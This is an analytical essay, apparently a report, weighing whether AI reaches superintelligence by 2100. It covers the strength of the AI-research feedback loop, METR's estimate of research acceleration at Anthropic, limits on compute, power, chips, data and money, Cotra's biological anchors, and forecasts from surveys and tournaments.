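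Counting only researchers as research effort can also make r look too high. Suppose the efficiency of AI software doubles three times while the number of researchers doubles twice. Dividing three by two gives r = 1.5. But if the computing power for experiments doubles four times in the same period, and matters as much as the number of researchers, then research effort doubles three times and r is only 1.

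The loop could be weaker still if better software adds more AI researchers but no more computing power for experiments. Only half of the research effort would then grow with A, and the loop would have half the strength it needs to sustain itself. But efficient software also lets each experiment use less computing power, so the same chips can run more experiments.

### Can better thinking replace experiments?

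AI researchers use a lot of computing power to test their ideas, for example by training small models with and without some change. Automated researchers could think of ideas much faster than people, but they would all have to share the same chips. Thorstad, drawing on the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, makes the general point that if one-tenth of the steps in an algorithm don't speed up, the whole algorithm can become at most ten times faster, however fast the other steps become.

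How serious this is depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose thinking and computing power contribute equally to research at the start, and then the amount of thinking grows a hundredfold while computing power stays the same. With an elasticity of 2, research speeds up about 30-fold. With an elasticity of 1, it speeds up tenfold. With an elasticity of 0.5, it speeds up less than twofold, and no amount of additional thinking could more than double its original speed.

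Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this elasticity in 2025, using data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, computing power and researchers were good substitutes. When they allowed for the possibility that experiments have to grow with the leading models, more of one input was of little use without more of the other. The dataset is too small to show which version is right.

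People inside the field disagree just as much. In an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that the company's Mythos model made them about four times as productive on average. Anthropic thought that doubling the pace of progress would take a productivity gain about ten times larger than it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that speeding up the staff 40-fold would much more than double the pace. With the equal shares above, a 40-fold increase in thinking multiplies the pace by 1.95 if the elasticity is 0.5, and by 6.3 if it is 1. Anthropic's estimate therefore makes sense only if computing power is very hard to replace.

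OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents. According to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026), the median answers were 40 percent of their team's headcount or 30 percent of its computing power. They would give up a larger share of headcount than of computing power, so computing power seems to be the scarcer input. If 60 percent of a team with agents can do as much as the whole team without them, the agents multiply each person's output by about 1.7.

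A large speedup in one step of AI training may shorten the whole process only slightly. In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models write and test algorithms, had made an important piece of Gemini's training code 23 percent faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1 percent. Anthropic reports much larger gains on an internal test in which models try to speed up training code. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast by April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. These gains may be larger partly because a test can start from slow code, whereas engineers had presumably been tuning Gemini's for years.

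### A doubled pace at Anthropic

In May 2026, Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much. Six months later, METR reached a different conclusion in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined benchmark scores for the company's unreleased models.

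METR's figure of 1.9 for the pace since October 2025 comes from Anthropic's version of Epoch's index and has a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that the pace had about doubled on well-specified tasks, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Eighty percent of the increase from 1 to 1.9 is 0.72, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use the same figure in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They point out that speeding up progress this much is a much bigger effect than making employees 1.7 times as productive, because labour is only one input to research.

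Lorica reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable ways of calculating it, and falls to 1.4 if METR includes models from other companies. METR saw two possible reasons for the lower figure, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, which would make the recent acceleration look too large, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do.

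OpenAI's figures show much less acceleration. Its own version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). That is about 1.2 times Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year for the field since late 2024.

| Comparison | Pace relative to the earlier trend |
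|---|---|
| METR, Anthropic's models | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, other ways of doing the calculation | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, models from all companies | 1.4 |
| OpenAI's index against Epoch AI's trend | 1.2 |

Part of the gap probably comes from different starting dates. Epoch AI found that three of four capability measures had sped up, apparently because of reasoning models. Its trend of 14 points a year starts in late 2024, when the first of these models came out, so it already includes much of that improvement. METR's comparison period began in March 2024, so it includes some of the slower progress before reasoning models. The gap may also exist partly because Anthropic is accelerating more than OpenAI.

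Outsiders can't check most of METR's evidence because Anthropic removed the majority of what METR had found most informative, saying it was confidential and could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that AI is speeding up the company's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much".

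In August, Anthropic said in the public version of a document that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described a figure above two as plausible. METR later judged that the public version understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

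METR also found no major bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next twelve months. This is one of its weaker findings. METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study, and Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic removed the analysis behind the finding.

### From faster typing to faster progress

Employees give much higher estimates than METR. In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because people had put little effort into their answers. An individual employee's productivity gain is also not the same as the whole company's.

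Gains from AI tend to be smaller for a whole organization than for a single task. In a METR (2026) survey published in May, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI tools but to produce only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. A controlled experiment would be better evidence, but METR (2026) had trouble running one. Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, which probably excluded the people who benefited most and made the measured effect too small.

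In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers were merging eight times as much code per day as they had in earlier years. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In July, METR (2026) calculated the gain in total output if the code was as good as before. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, a standard formula multiplies total output by 8^0.5, or about 2.8. Other versions of the formula also gave more than 2.

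If labour accounts for half of research and the elasticity of substitution is 1, a 2.8-fold labour gain speeds up research by a factor of 2.8^0.5, or about 1.7, which matches the figure from METR's study. The match is partly luck, since every step contains a guess, but explaining METR's result clearly doesn't require a twelvefold gain in productivity.

The same comparison suggests that Anthropic's estimate from the spring was too pessimistic. Anthropic had thought that doubling the pace would require an uplift of about 40, but METR found that the pace had nearly doubled when even the staff's generous estimates of uplift were around 12. Thinking may therefore replace computing power more easily than Anthropic assumed. But METR ruled out only faster growth in *training* compute as the cause, so more computing power for experiments could have contributed.

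### Who has the ideas

So far, AI mostly carries out research that people have planned. OpenAI estimates that its agents finished 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help in October, up from 23 percent in March. Success on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13 to 35 percent. The agents succeeded 79 percent of the time when monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent when writing code for the systems that serve models to users. Some of the improvement may come from researchers getting better at choosing which tasks to delegate.

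OpenAI also asked its researchers where the central ideas behind its latest models came from. They credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, some pretraining researchers said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One said that his or her main idea had worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers still complained that the agents lack "research taste", the ability to tell which ideas are worth pursuing, but one had no confidence that people would keep this advantage for long.

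Whether AI can acquire research taste is closely related to whether its skill will stop at what a computer can check. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI research is checkable, since a program can measure whether a change improved a model. Noahpinion reports that he compares it to mathematics, where in about three years AI went from failing to add four-digit numbers reliably to solving a Millennium Prize problem. He also expects an automated researcher to do about 50 times as much work per week as a person, because it works about ten times as fast and never stops.

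Patel is right about small changes, which researchers can test in hours. But the benefits of a new approach may appear only after an expensive training run that takes months, and no one can repeat such a run thousands of times to teach a model good judgement. METR's finding that models design poor tests of AI also suggests that some parts of AI research are very hard to check.

The companies expect the loop to get stronger. OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that carries out well-defined research under human direction, and it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It also said it does not know how to achieve full recursive self-improvement safely, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). Kumari's *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of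 self-improvement* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, strongly expects the current pace of progress to lead to self-improvement of this kind. Anthropic writes that an AI able to design and develop its own successor is "not inevitable" but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. Both companies have reasons to impress investors, but their detailed figures are more modest than these expectations.

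### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

In September 2026, before METR's report, Naam estimated that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He agrees that AI already makes researchers more productive and can help train smaller models, and he expects it to improve itself autonomously at some point. He doubts this will lead to a runaway without a major conceptual breakthrough, because research will still have diminishing returns even when AI does all of it.

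Much of his evidence is the gap between METR's results and real research at OpenAI. On research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the company's models succeeded without help only 86 percent of the time. In July they could handle tasks of about 15 minutes with 80 percent reliability. Extending METR's trend would have predicted tasks of about four hours, 16 times as long. To improve itself without people, an AI would have to complete many research tasks in sequence, some of which take people weeks or months.

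In a second article, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam argues that huge numbers of agents would not make up for this. More agents can solve many problems at once, but in the experiments he examined, adding agents quickly stopped helping with harder problems. In the growth model, this means a low λ, and so a low r. If he is right, Patel's tireless researchers would contribute much less than expected from their hours of work. Naam acknowledges that there is little experimental data so far.

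His estimate and METR's look incompatible, but they answer different questions. METR measured how much faster progress has become, while Naam asked whether the loop could keep going without more outside resources. The growth model connects the two. Let s be the strength of the loop: a 1 percent gain in capability leads, through the extra research it makes possible, to a further gain of s percent. That gain leads to another of s² percent, and so on. If s is below 1, the total is:

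1 + s + s² + s³ + … = 1/(1 − s)

So the loop multiplies the long-run pace of progress by 1/(1 − s). If AI does all the research, s equals r and the result is the same as before. If AI does only part of it, s is smaller. The loop sustains itself when s reaches 1.

If Naam measures strength in a comparable way, his estimate implies an s between 0.1 and 0.2, and AI should speed up progress by a factor of 1.11 to 1.25. METR's figure of 1.7 implies an s of about 0.41. If AI accounts for 80 percent of the acceleration across METR's range of 1.3 to 3, then s is between about 0.19 and 0.62. The bottom of that range agrees with Naam's highest value, and the top is still well below 1. METR's claim that progress has doubled is therefore compatible with Naam's claim that the loop can't yet sustain itself.

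Naam and METR also looked at different systems. Naam used public results and OpenAI's figures up to July, while METR's data included Anthropic models that finished training as late as October. If AI's contribution grew quickly between those months, both could have been accurate for their dates.

The formula applies to a loop that has run for a long time at constant strength, and neither condition holds at present. A sudden improvement in coding agents can speed up research temporarily, until researchers have used up the easy gains it makes possible. If that is happening now, 0.41 is too high. But AI is also taking over more of the research, which raises s. If s is 0.41 and AI now does half the work that matters, full automation might raise s to about 0.8. If AI does only a third, s might reach 1.2. Nobody knows the share well enough to say whether s will end up above or below the threshold.

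### How much depends on the answer

If s rises above 1 and stays there for long, H2 is almost certainly true. Even if r were only 1.2 and the first doubling took a year, AI software would become a million times more efficient within about seven years. The main ways H1 could still be true are that intelligence has a limit not far above the human level, or that the loop improves machines only in fields where a computer can check the results.

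A weak loop is much less decisive. If r is again 0.7, AI does all the research, and nobody adds chips or staff, each doubling of software efficiency takes longer than the last. There would still be time for about 14 doublings by 2100, making the software about 16,000 times more efficient. That is a lot of progress for the pessimistic case, but nobody knows whether it would be enough for superintelligence.

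Noahpinion is increasingly sceptical that the explosion is the right thing to argue about, because at the present steady rate AI would become superhuman in most fields within "a fairly small number of years" anyway. But that rate depends on resources from outside the loop. When r is below 1, long-run growth is proportional to n, the rate at which companies add chips and staff. If n falls to zero, each doubling takes longer than the one before.

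## Whether computing power can grow for long enough

Companies cannot keep adding chips at today's rate until 2100, and the two sides disagree about whether they need to. According to Epoch AI, the computation that developers use to train AI models has grown 4.4-fold per year since 2010, mostly because they have spent more money. A defender of H1 can therefore argue that recent progress comes from a burst of spending, which must end when companies can't pay any more. If machines are still far from superintelligence then, the remaining progress could take centuries. A defender of H2 can answer that enough growth remains before the burst ends, or that slow growth over the following seventy years will be enough.

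### Current growth rates

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives these rates as of November:

| Quantity | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Computation used to train leading language models, since 2020 | 5-fold |
| Cost of training | 3.5-fold |
| Computing power of all AI chips sold per quarter, since 2024 | 2.5-fold |
| Computing power per dollar spent on AI chips, since 2023 | 1.49-fold |

Multiplying the yearly growth in cost (3.5-fold) by the yearly growth in computing power per dollar (1.49-fold) gives 5.2-fold, which is about the growth in training computation. If spending stopped growing and chips kept getting cheaper at the same rate, training computation would grow only about 1.5-fold per year.

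The world's total AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The leading companies have grown faster by taking a larger share of the total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI chips, weighted by power, at the end of 2025. If they have 20 percent, and their computing power quadruples every year while the world's total triples every year, they will have about 80 percent within five years, and after that they can't grow much faster than the total.

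Developers also need less computation each year to reach the same level of capability, because their algorithms and training data improve. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10-fold per year for this gain, with an 80 percent chance that it is between 2-fold and 50-fold. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts it at about 3-fold, based on how fast the price of running open models has fallen after allowing for cheaper chips. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, estimates only 1.6-fold for models of a fixed size trained on a fixed amount of data. Over ten years, a 1.6-fold yearly gain compounds to a factor of 110 and a 10-fold gain to ten billion, so this is the least certain number in the argument.

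Gains in algorithmic efficiency may also depend on growth in computing power. An earlier study estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested the main innovations of those years in small models and could explain a factor of less than 100, even after adding estimates for innovations they hadn't tested. Much of the rest appeared only as the models grew. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6 times as efficient as an older design in a training run of 10¹⁵ operations, but 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If this pattern holds for today's much larger models, efficiency will improve more slowly once training runs stop growing. Nobody has tested that directly, and Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their results to training runs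 that use more than 100,000 times as much computation as their experiments.

### Electric power

AI used tens of gigawatts worldwide in mid-2026, about as much as New York State uses at its peak, and demand from data centres has roughly doubled every year. Ostrovsky (2026) calculates in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that AI data centres in the United States could need 100 gigawatts by 2030 if this growth continues, compared with the average of 120 gigawatts that all of American industry used in 2025. A single training run might need 10 gigawatts. The country's largest power plant can generate only 7, so developers would have to spread the run over several sites linked by fibre-optic cable.

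Ostrovsky expects the United States to supply enough power, because electricity costs little compared with chips, and companies that can afford the chips can usually pay for the power. They can also avoid waiting for a grid connection by generating their own, as xAI did when it used gas turbines to get a 140-megawatt data centre running in 122 days. But the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* notes that many on-site gas power projects are still at an early stage, and that such plants cannot easily follow AI's rapid swings in demand.

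Electricity supply is unlikely to stop the growth of computing power before 2030, but it will slow that growth soon afterwards. Data centres of all kinds already use about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity, according to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026). If their consumption doubled every year, in about six years they would need as much electricity as the whole world generates now.

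### Chips

Chip production may be a tighter limit. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, the podcaster Rob Wiblin points out that the number of machines that print advanced chips is growing by only 20 percent a year. AI companies have grown much faster than that, partly by buying chips and memory that would otherwise have gone into phones, games consoles and ordinary computers. By 2030 they will be using a huge fraction of the world's output, leaving little to divert.

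There are already signs of a shortage. The cost of a given amount of computing power used to fall by about 30 percent a year, but the rent for an H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, rose by half between December 2025 and July 2026. New AI computing power grew about 6-fold in 2023 and has grown 2.5-fold per year since. Growth may have slowed further recently, but Epoch AI says the evidence is not statistically significant and might only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

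### Training data

Ostrovsky notes that developers already train their largest models on a significant share of all the text on the internet. The supply of human writing therefore can't grow 5-fold every year. If a model has used a tenth of the available text, only one more tenfold increase is possible.

Developers have responded by improving their data and making more of it. They filter out poor text, have models write new examples, and pay for practice tasks on which a model can learn by trial and error. Epoch AI's essay suggests that most of the measured efficiency gains may come from better data. One technique is distillation, in which a small model learns from the answers of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities with about 3 percent of the training computation. Distillation reduces the computation needed for existing abilities,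 but it requires a larger model that already has them.

Data could be a serious limit in fields where answers are harder to check, but it is not one in mathematics and programming, where computers can generate new problems and check the answers.

### Money

Epoch AI estimated in May that the world's spending on AI chips and data centres would approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 percent of the world economy. The largest cloud companies have been raising their investment by about 70 percent a year. If all AI investment grew at that rate, it would equal today's entire world economy in about nine years. Growth this fast therefore has to end, unless AI makes the economy grow far faster than it ever has.

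Growth in computing power could end much earlier if investors lose confidence. In June, Epoch AI found that investment by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter, according to the summary in its *AI data centers*. The companies would then have to borrow or use their savings.

Borrowing was still easy in August 2026, when Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* traced nearly $50 billion of debt for Anthropic's expansion and concluded that money was unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth in computing power. Broadcom, which helps make chips for Anthropic and profits when Anthropic uses more of them, had promised to cover most of any losses on $30 billion of this debt. Most of the protected debt paid 5.75 percent interest, and investors lent another $4.5 billion without that protection at 8.5 percent.

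Investors became more pessimistic about AI in the autumn. On 25 November, the Nasdaq-100 index briefly fell 20 percent below its October record, and an index of chip makers was more than 43 percent below its June record, according to CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026). Bonds of CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, were yielding almost 18 percent. Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout* reported that the cost of insuring against a default by Oracle, Alphabet, SpaceX or CoreWeave had reached a record. Shares fell again on 4 December after reports that OpenAI's revenue had been flat for two months, at about $50 billion a year, and was nearly 20 percent below the company's target (Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026)).

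The Democrats' victory in the November midterm elections added to the worries. Analysts at the bank UBS then estimated that construction pauses could threaten about 30 percent of the data centre capacity the United States was expected to add in 2028, according to The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026).

These events make Epoch AI's August conclusion look too optimistic and make a slowdown before 2030 more likely, but they are weak evidence about 2100. Existing chips would remain usable after a fall in share prices, and even flat spending would keep adding better chips for years. Developers could also spend more on each problem. Wiblin cites a Redwood Research analysis which found that AI completes METR's tasks for about 3 percent of what a person would cost. A company could therefore run a model for about 30 times as long on an important problem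 before it became as expensive as an employee, though this would be a one-time improvement.

### Cotra's biological comparison

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate when there would be enough computing power for transformative AI, meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her draft report was for several years the best-known attempt to forecast such a date from growth in computing power.

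Cotra first estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020, using biology to set a range. The low end is the computation a human brain performs while a person grows up. Carlsmith's estimate for the brain is 10¹⁵ operations per second, which gives 10²⁴ operations over the first 10⁹ seconds of life (about 32 years). Cotra expected machines to need more, because engineers' first designs would probably learn less efficiently than a child.

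The high end is the computation done by all the nervous systems in the history of evolution, about 10⁴¹ operations. Shulman and Bostrom's count of neurons gives a similar number. If 10²⁵ neurons each perform one operation per second for a billion years (about 3 × 10¹⁶ seconds), the total is 3 × 10⁴¹ operations.

Between these extremes, Cotra considered a neural network that does about as much computing as a brain and learns by ordinary machine learning. The longer such a network has to act before getting feedback, the more training it needs. One that gets feedback after every word needs far less than one that has to finish a month-long project first. She spread her probability over all these possibilities, then forecast changes in algorithms, chip prices and spending to estimate when somebody could afford the training run.

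| Sufficient computation affordable by | Cotra, 2020 | With superforecasters' inputs, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 8% | 3% |
| 2050 | 46% | 20% |
| 2100 | 78% | 61% |

The right-hand column comes from *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, in which Hadshar kept Cotra's biological estimates but replaced some of the other inputs with forecasts by people who had done very well in earlier forecasting tournaments. This moved the median date for transformative AI to about 2080. Cotra's median was 2050 in the original report, and in 2022 she changed it to 2040, partly because she now thought that AI able to automate AI research would be enough.

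The largest training run of publicly known size, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, according to Epoch AI. That is 500 times the figure for a human lifetime and 200 trillion times less than the figure for evolution. Since Grok 4 was not human-level AI, Cotra was right that machines would need more computation than a child, at least with present methods. The rest of her range is so wide that today's runs provide little evidence about it. Her comparison is now mainly of historical interest, because people can study how much models improve with more computation.

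### Seventy years of slow growth

Suppose training computation grows 4-fold per year until 2030 and then only 1.2-fold per year, the rate at which the industry is now adding chip-printing machines. It would grow 256-fold (4⁴) in the four years to 2030 and about 350,000-fold (1.2⁷⁰) in the seventy years after that. Most of the century's growth would therefore come after the burst of spending had ended, so a slowdown in AI in 2030 would not rule out superintelligence by 2100.

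Together, the two periods multiply training computation by about 90 million. Training runs would then grow from Grok 4's size to 4.5 × 10³⁴ operations. Reaching even Cotra's figure for evolution would require another factor of about 2 million from better algorithms and data by 2100, or a gain of 22 percent per year. Gundlach's low estimate of the present gain is 60 percent per year.

These factors look more impressive than they are, because capability has risen much more slowly than computation. While training computation has grown 5-fold per year, the best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index has risen by a steady 14 points per year. If each 5-fold increase continues to buy the same improvement, we can convert any amount of growth into years of progress at the present pace:

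| Scenario | Growth in training computation | Years of growth at the present rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold per year to 2030, then none | 256 | 3.4 |
| None until 2036, then 1.2-fold per year to 2100 | 117,000 | 7.3 |
| 4-fold per year to 2030, then 1.2-fold to 2100 | 90 million | 11.4 |

Seventy years of slow growth therefore equal about eight years at today's rate. Defenders of H2 who rely on computing power alone have to believe that roughly eleven more years of the present kind of progress would produce superintelligence. That is plausible, given how far AI has come in the past eleven years, but the argument is much weaker than a factor of 90 million makes it seem. Their position is stronger if they also count seventy years of new ideas, not all of which require larger training runs.

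### Costs that stop growth altogether

Even 1.2-fold growth a year may be too much to expect for seventy years, since it would multiply computing power about 350,000 times. If American AI data centres use 100 gigawatts in 2030 and chips never become more efficient, that much growth would require power equal to about a fifth of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Nearly all the growth would have to come from more efficient chips.

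If the power supply grows by 3 percent a year, it will be about 8 times as large after seventy years, and chips will have to do about 44,000 times as many operations per joule. An H100 uses roughly 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. A 44,000-fold improvement would reduce that to about 5,000 times the minimum energy for erasing a single bit. This wouldn't break any physical law, but one operation involves many bits, so ordinary chips would be getting close to the limit, and growth in computing power could well stop before 2100.

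Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, make the most detailed case that costs are prohibitive. They expect hardware to improve by at most about 100-fold in 15 years, and give a 16 percent chance that AI will be able to do a person's work for less than $25 an hour by 2043. They put the chance of building enough chip factories and power plants by then at 46 percent, assuming the earlier steps succeed.

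Their estimate depends heavily on the assumption that a brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations per second. Carlsmith's preferred figure is at least 100,000 times lower, and if he is right, most of the gap they describe between chips and brains disappears. Their limit on hardware progress is also less pessimistic than it sounds, since 100-fold in 15 years is 36 percent a year. They expect much better odds after 2043. H2 would also be met by a single superintelligent machine, even if it cost a million dollars an hour to run.

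### When more computing stops helping

The more serious objection is that extra computing may not give machines the abilities they lack. Wiblin lists learning from few examples, coping with situations very unlike the training data, and original insight. He also describes a Stockholm café that Andon Labs had an AI system manage. The system hired staff and arranged the electricity supply, but it also ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen that couldn't cook them, and the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. Nobody knows whether a model trained with a thousand times as much computation would run the café well or only write better software.

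Sceptics have underestimated scaling before. In October 2025, many people in the industry thought that useful AI agents would need a major new idea, such as a way to keep learning on the job. Two months later, programmers were handing whole projects to Claude Opus 4.5. Wiblin knows of no better explanation for the improvement than more data, computing power and reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that scaling closes some apparent gaps in AI's abilities, at least in programming.

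A long plateau in capability while computing power kept growing would be strong evidence for H1. If training runs grew 1,000 times larger between 2030 and 2050 but models got no better at managing a business or choosing a research direction, the claim that scale is enough would have been tested and found false. H2 could then still be true only if somebody found a different method by 2100.

If computing power and capability both stopped growing because AI earned too little to pay for new chips, the evidence for H1 would be weaker, since nobody would know what larger models could have done. The plateau would still count as evidence, because unprofitable research is an ordinary obstacle to technological progress. A plateau that followed a legal ban on new data centres would provide almost no evidence about which hypothesis is true.

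## What surveys, forecasters and models predict

Growth in computing power gives no firm date for superintelligence, so several organisations have asked AI researchers and experienced forecasters for estimates. Most of the questions are about human-level AI. If human-level AI arrives by 2100, H2 becomes much more likely, but there would still have to be enough time left to develop superintelligence.

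### Surveys of AI researchers

In October 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals or conferences. It told them to assume that science continues without disruption, which is close to the "unhampered" condition in H2. Some estimated when unaided AI would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecasts gave a 50 percent chance by 2047. Others estimated when people could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers, which AI Impacts calls full automation of labour. Their combined forecasts gave a 50 percent chance by 2116.

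AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the 1,580 respondents expected both milestones earlier than the previous group had.

| Survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | – |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
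| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The dates in the last two columns contradict each other. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. Slow adoption can't explain the gap, because both questions are about what machines could do, not what employers will buy. Different researchers answered the two questions, but the two groups were similar, so this can hardly explain a gap of 56 years. AI Impacts doesn't know what caused it. Perhaps "task" makes people think of something short and well defined, like a benchmark question, while "occupation" makes them think of everything a surgeon or a judge does.

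The wording matters a great deal for H2, because the 2042 date would give an even chance of having at least 58 years to get from human-level AI to superintelligence, while the 2098 date would give an even chance of having less than three.

AI Impacts also asked some people for the year in which the probability would reach a given level, and others for the probability by a given year. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines the answers to questions about tasks and occupations into a single forecast, with a 20 percent chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80 percent chance by 2103. It recommends quoting two such points instead of a median year, because a single year doesn't show how uncertain the researchers are.

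The sample may be biased in either direction. Only about 10 percent of the 19,874 people invited to the 2024 survey replied. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because these companies now publish less in the places where AI Impacts looked for names. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that surveys of AI researchers may include too many people who are optimistic about their field.

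Few surveys have asked about superintelligence itself. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* reports Müller and Bostrom's survey of 2012 and 2013, in which the median respondent gave human-level AI a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2040 to 2050 and a 90 percent chance by 2075. The median estimate for superintelligence following within thirty years was 75 percent. Multiplying the 90 and 75 percent figures gives about a 68 percent chance of superintelligence by 2105, but this is only a rough guide because the product of two medians can differ from the median of the product.

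In October 2026, the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers when they expected superintelligence. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 21 percent expected it in six to ten years and 13 percent thought it might take more than 25 years. About 6 percent thought it already exists, so some of them must have been using a much weaker definition than Bostrom's. Just over half thought even human-level AI would require a fundamental breakthrough. The sample is too small to give much weight to any of these figures.

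### A tournament about the year 2100

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament for 80 superforecasters (people with an excellent record in earlier tournaments) and 89 experts on AI and other risks. They worked in teams for four months, wrote down their reasons and tried to persuade one another. The institute couldn't wait until 2100 to see who was right, so on the long-range questions it rewarded people for correctly predicting other participants' forecasts.

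One question was whether Bostrom would affirm by a certain year that human-level AI exists. Hadshar gives the median answers:

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (about 30) | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts (12 to 15) | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| AI experts only (5) | 9% | 46% | 87% |

The groups' forecasts differed by a factor of two for 2050 but by only 10 to 12 percentage points for 2100. Discussion narrowed the spread of the superforecasters' answers by 42 percent. The spread among the five AI experts tripled, but one person changing their mind could have caused that.

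The superforecasters gave very different answers in a survey after the tournament. They put the chance of human-level AI by 2070 at only 13 percent, whereas a straight line between their tournament forecasts for 2050 and 2100 gives about 42 percent. The survey defined human-level AI more strictly, as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or transform the world just as profoundly, but this can't explain all the inconsistencies. About 26 percent of the superforecasters gave human-level AI at least an even chance by 2070, while 38 percent agreed that it would arise within fifty years, meaning by 2072. As a group, the superforecasters also thought a certain kind of economic boom was slightly more likely by 2070 than by 2100, even though any boom by 2070 would also count as one by 2100.

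The forecasters are good at predicting elections and wars a year or so ahead, but there is little evidence that their skill extends to technology or to events many decades away. Inconsistencies in their answers suggest that many of them had no settled view.

### A panel that answers every month

The institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, has surveyed AI experts and superforecasters regularly since June 2025. In the first three rounds, experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

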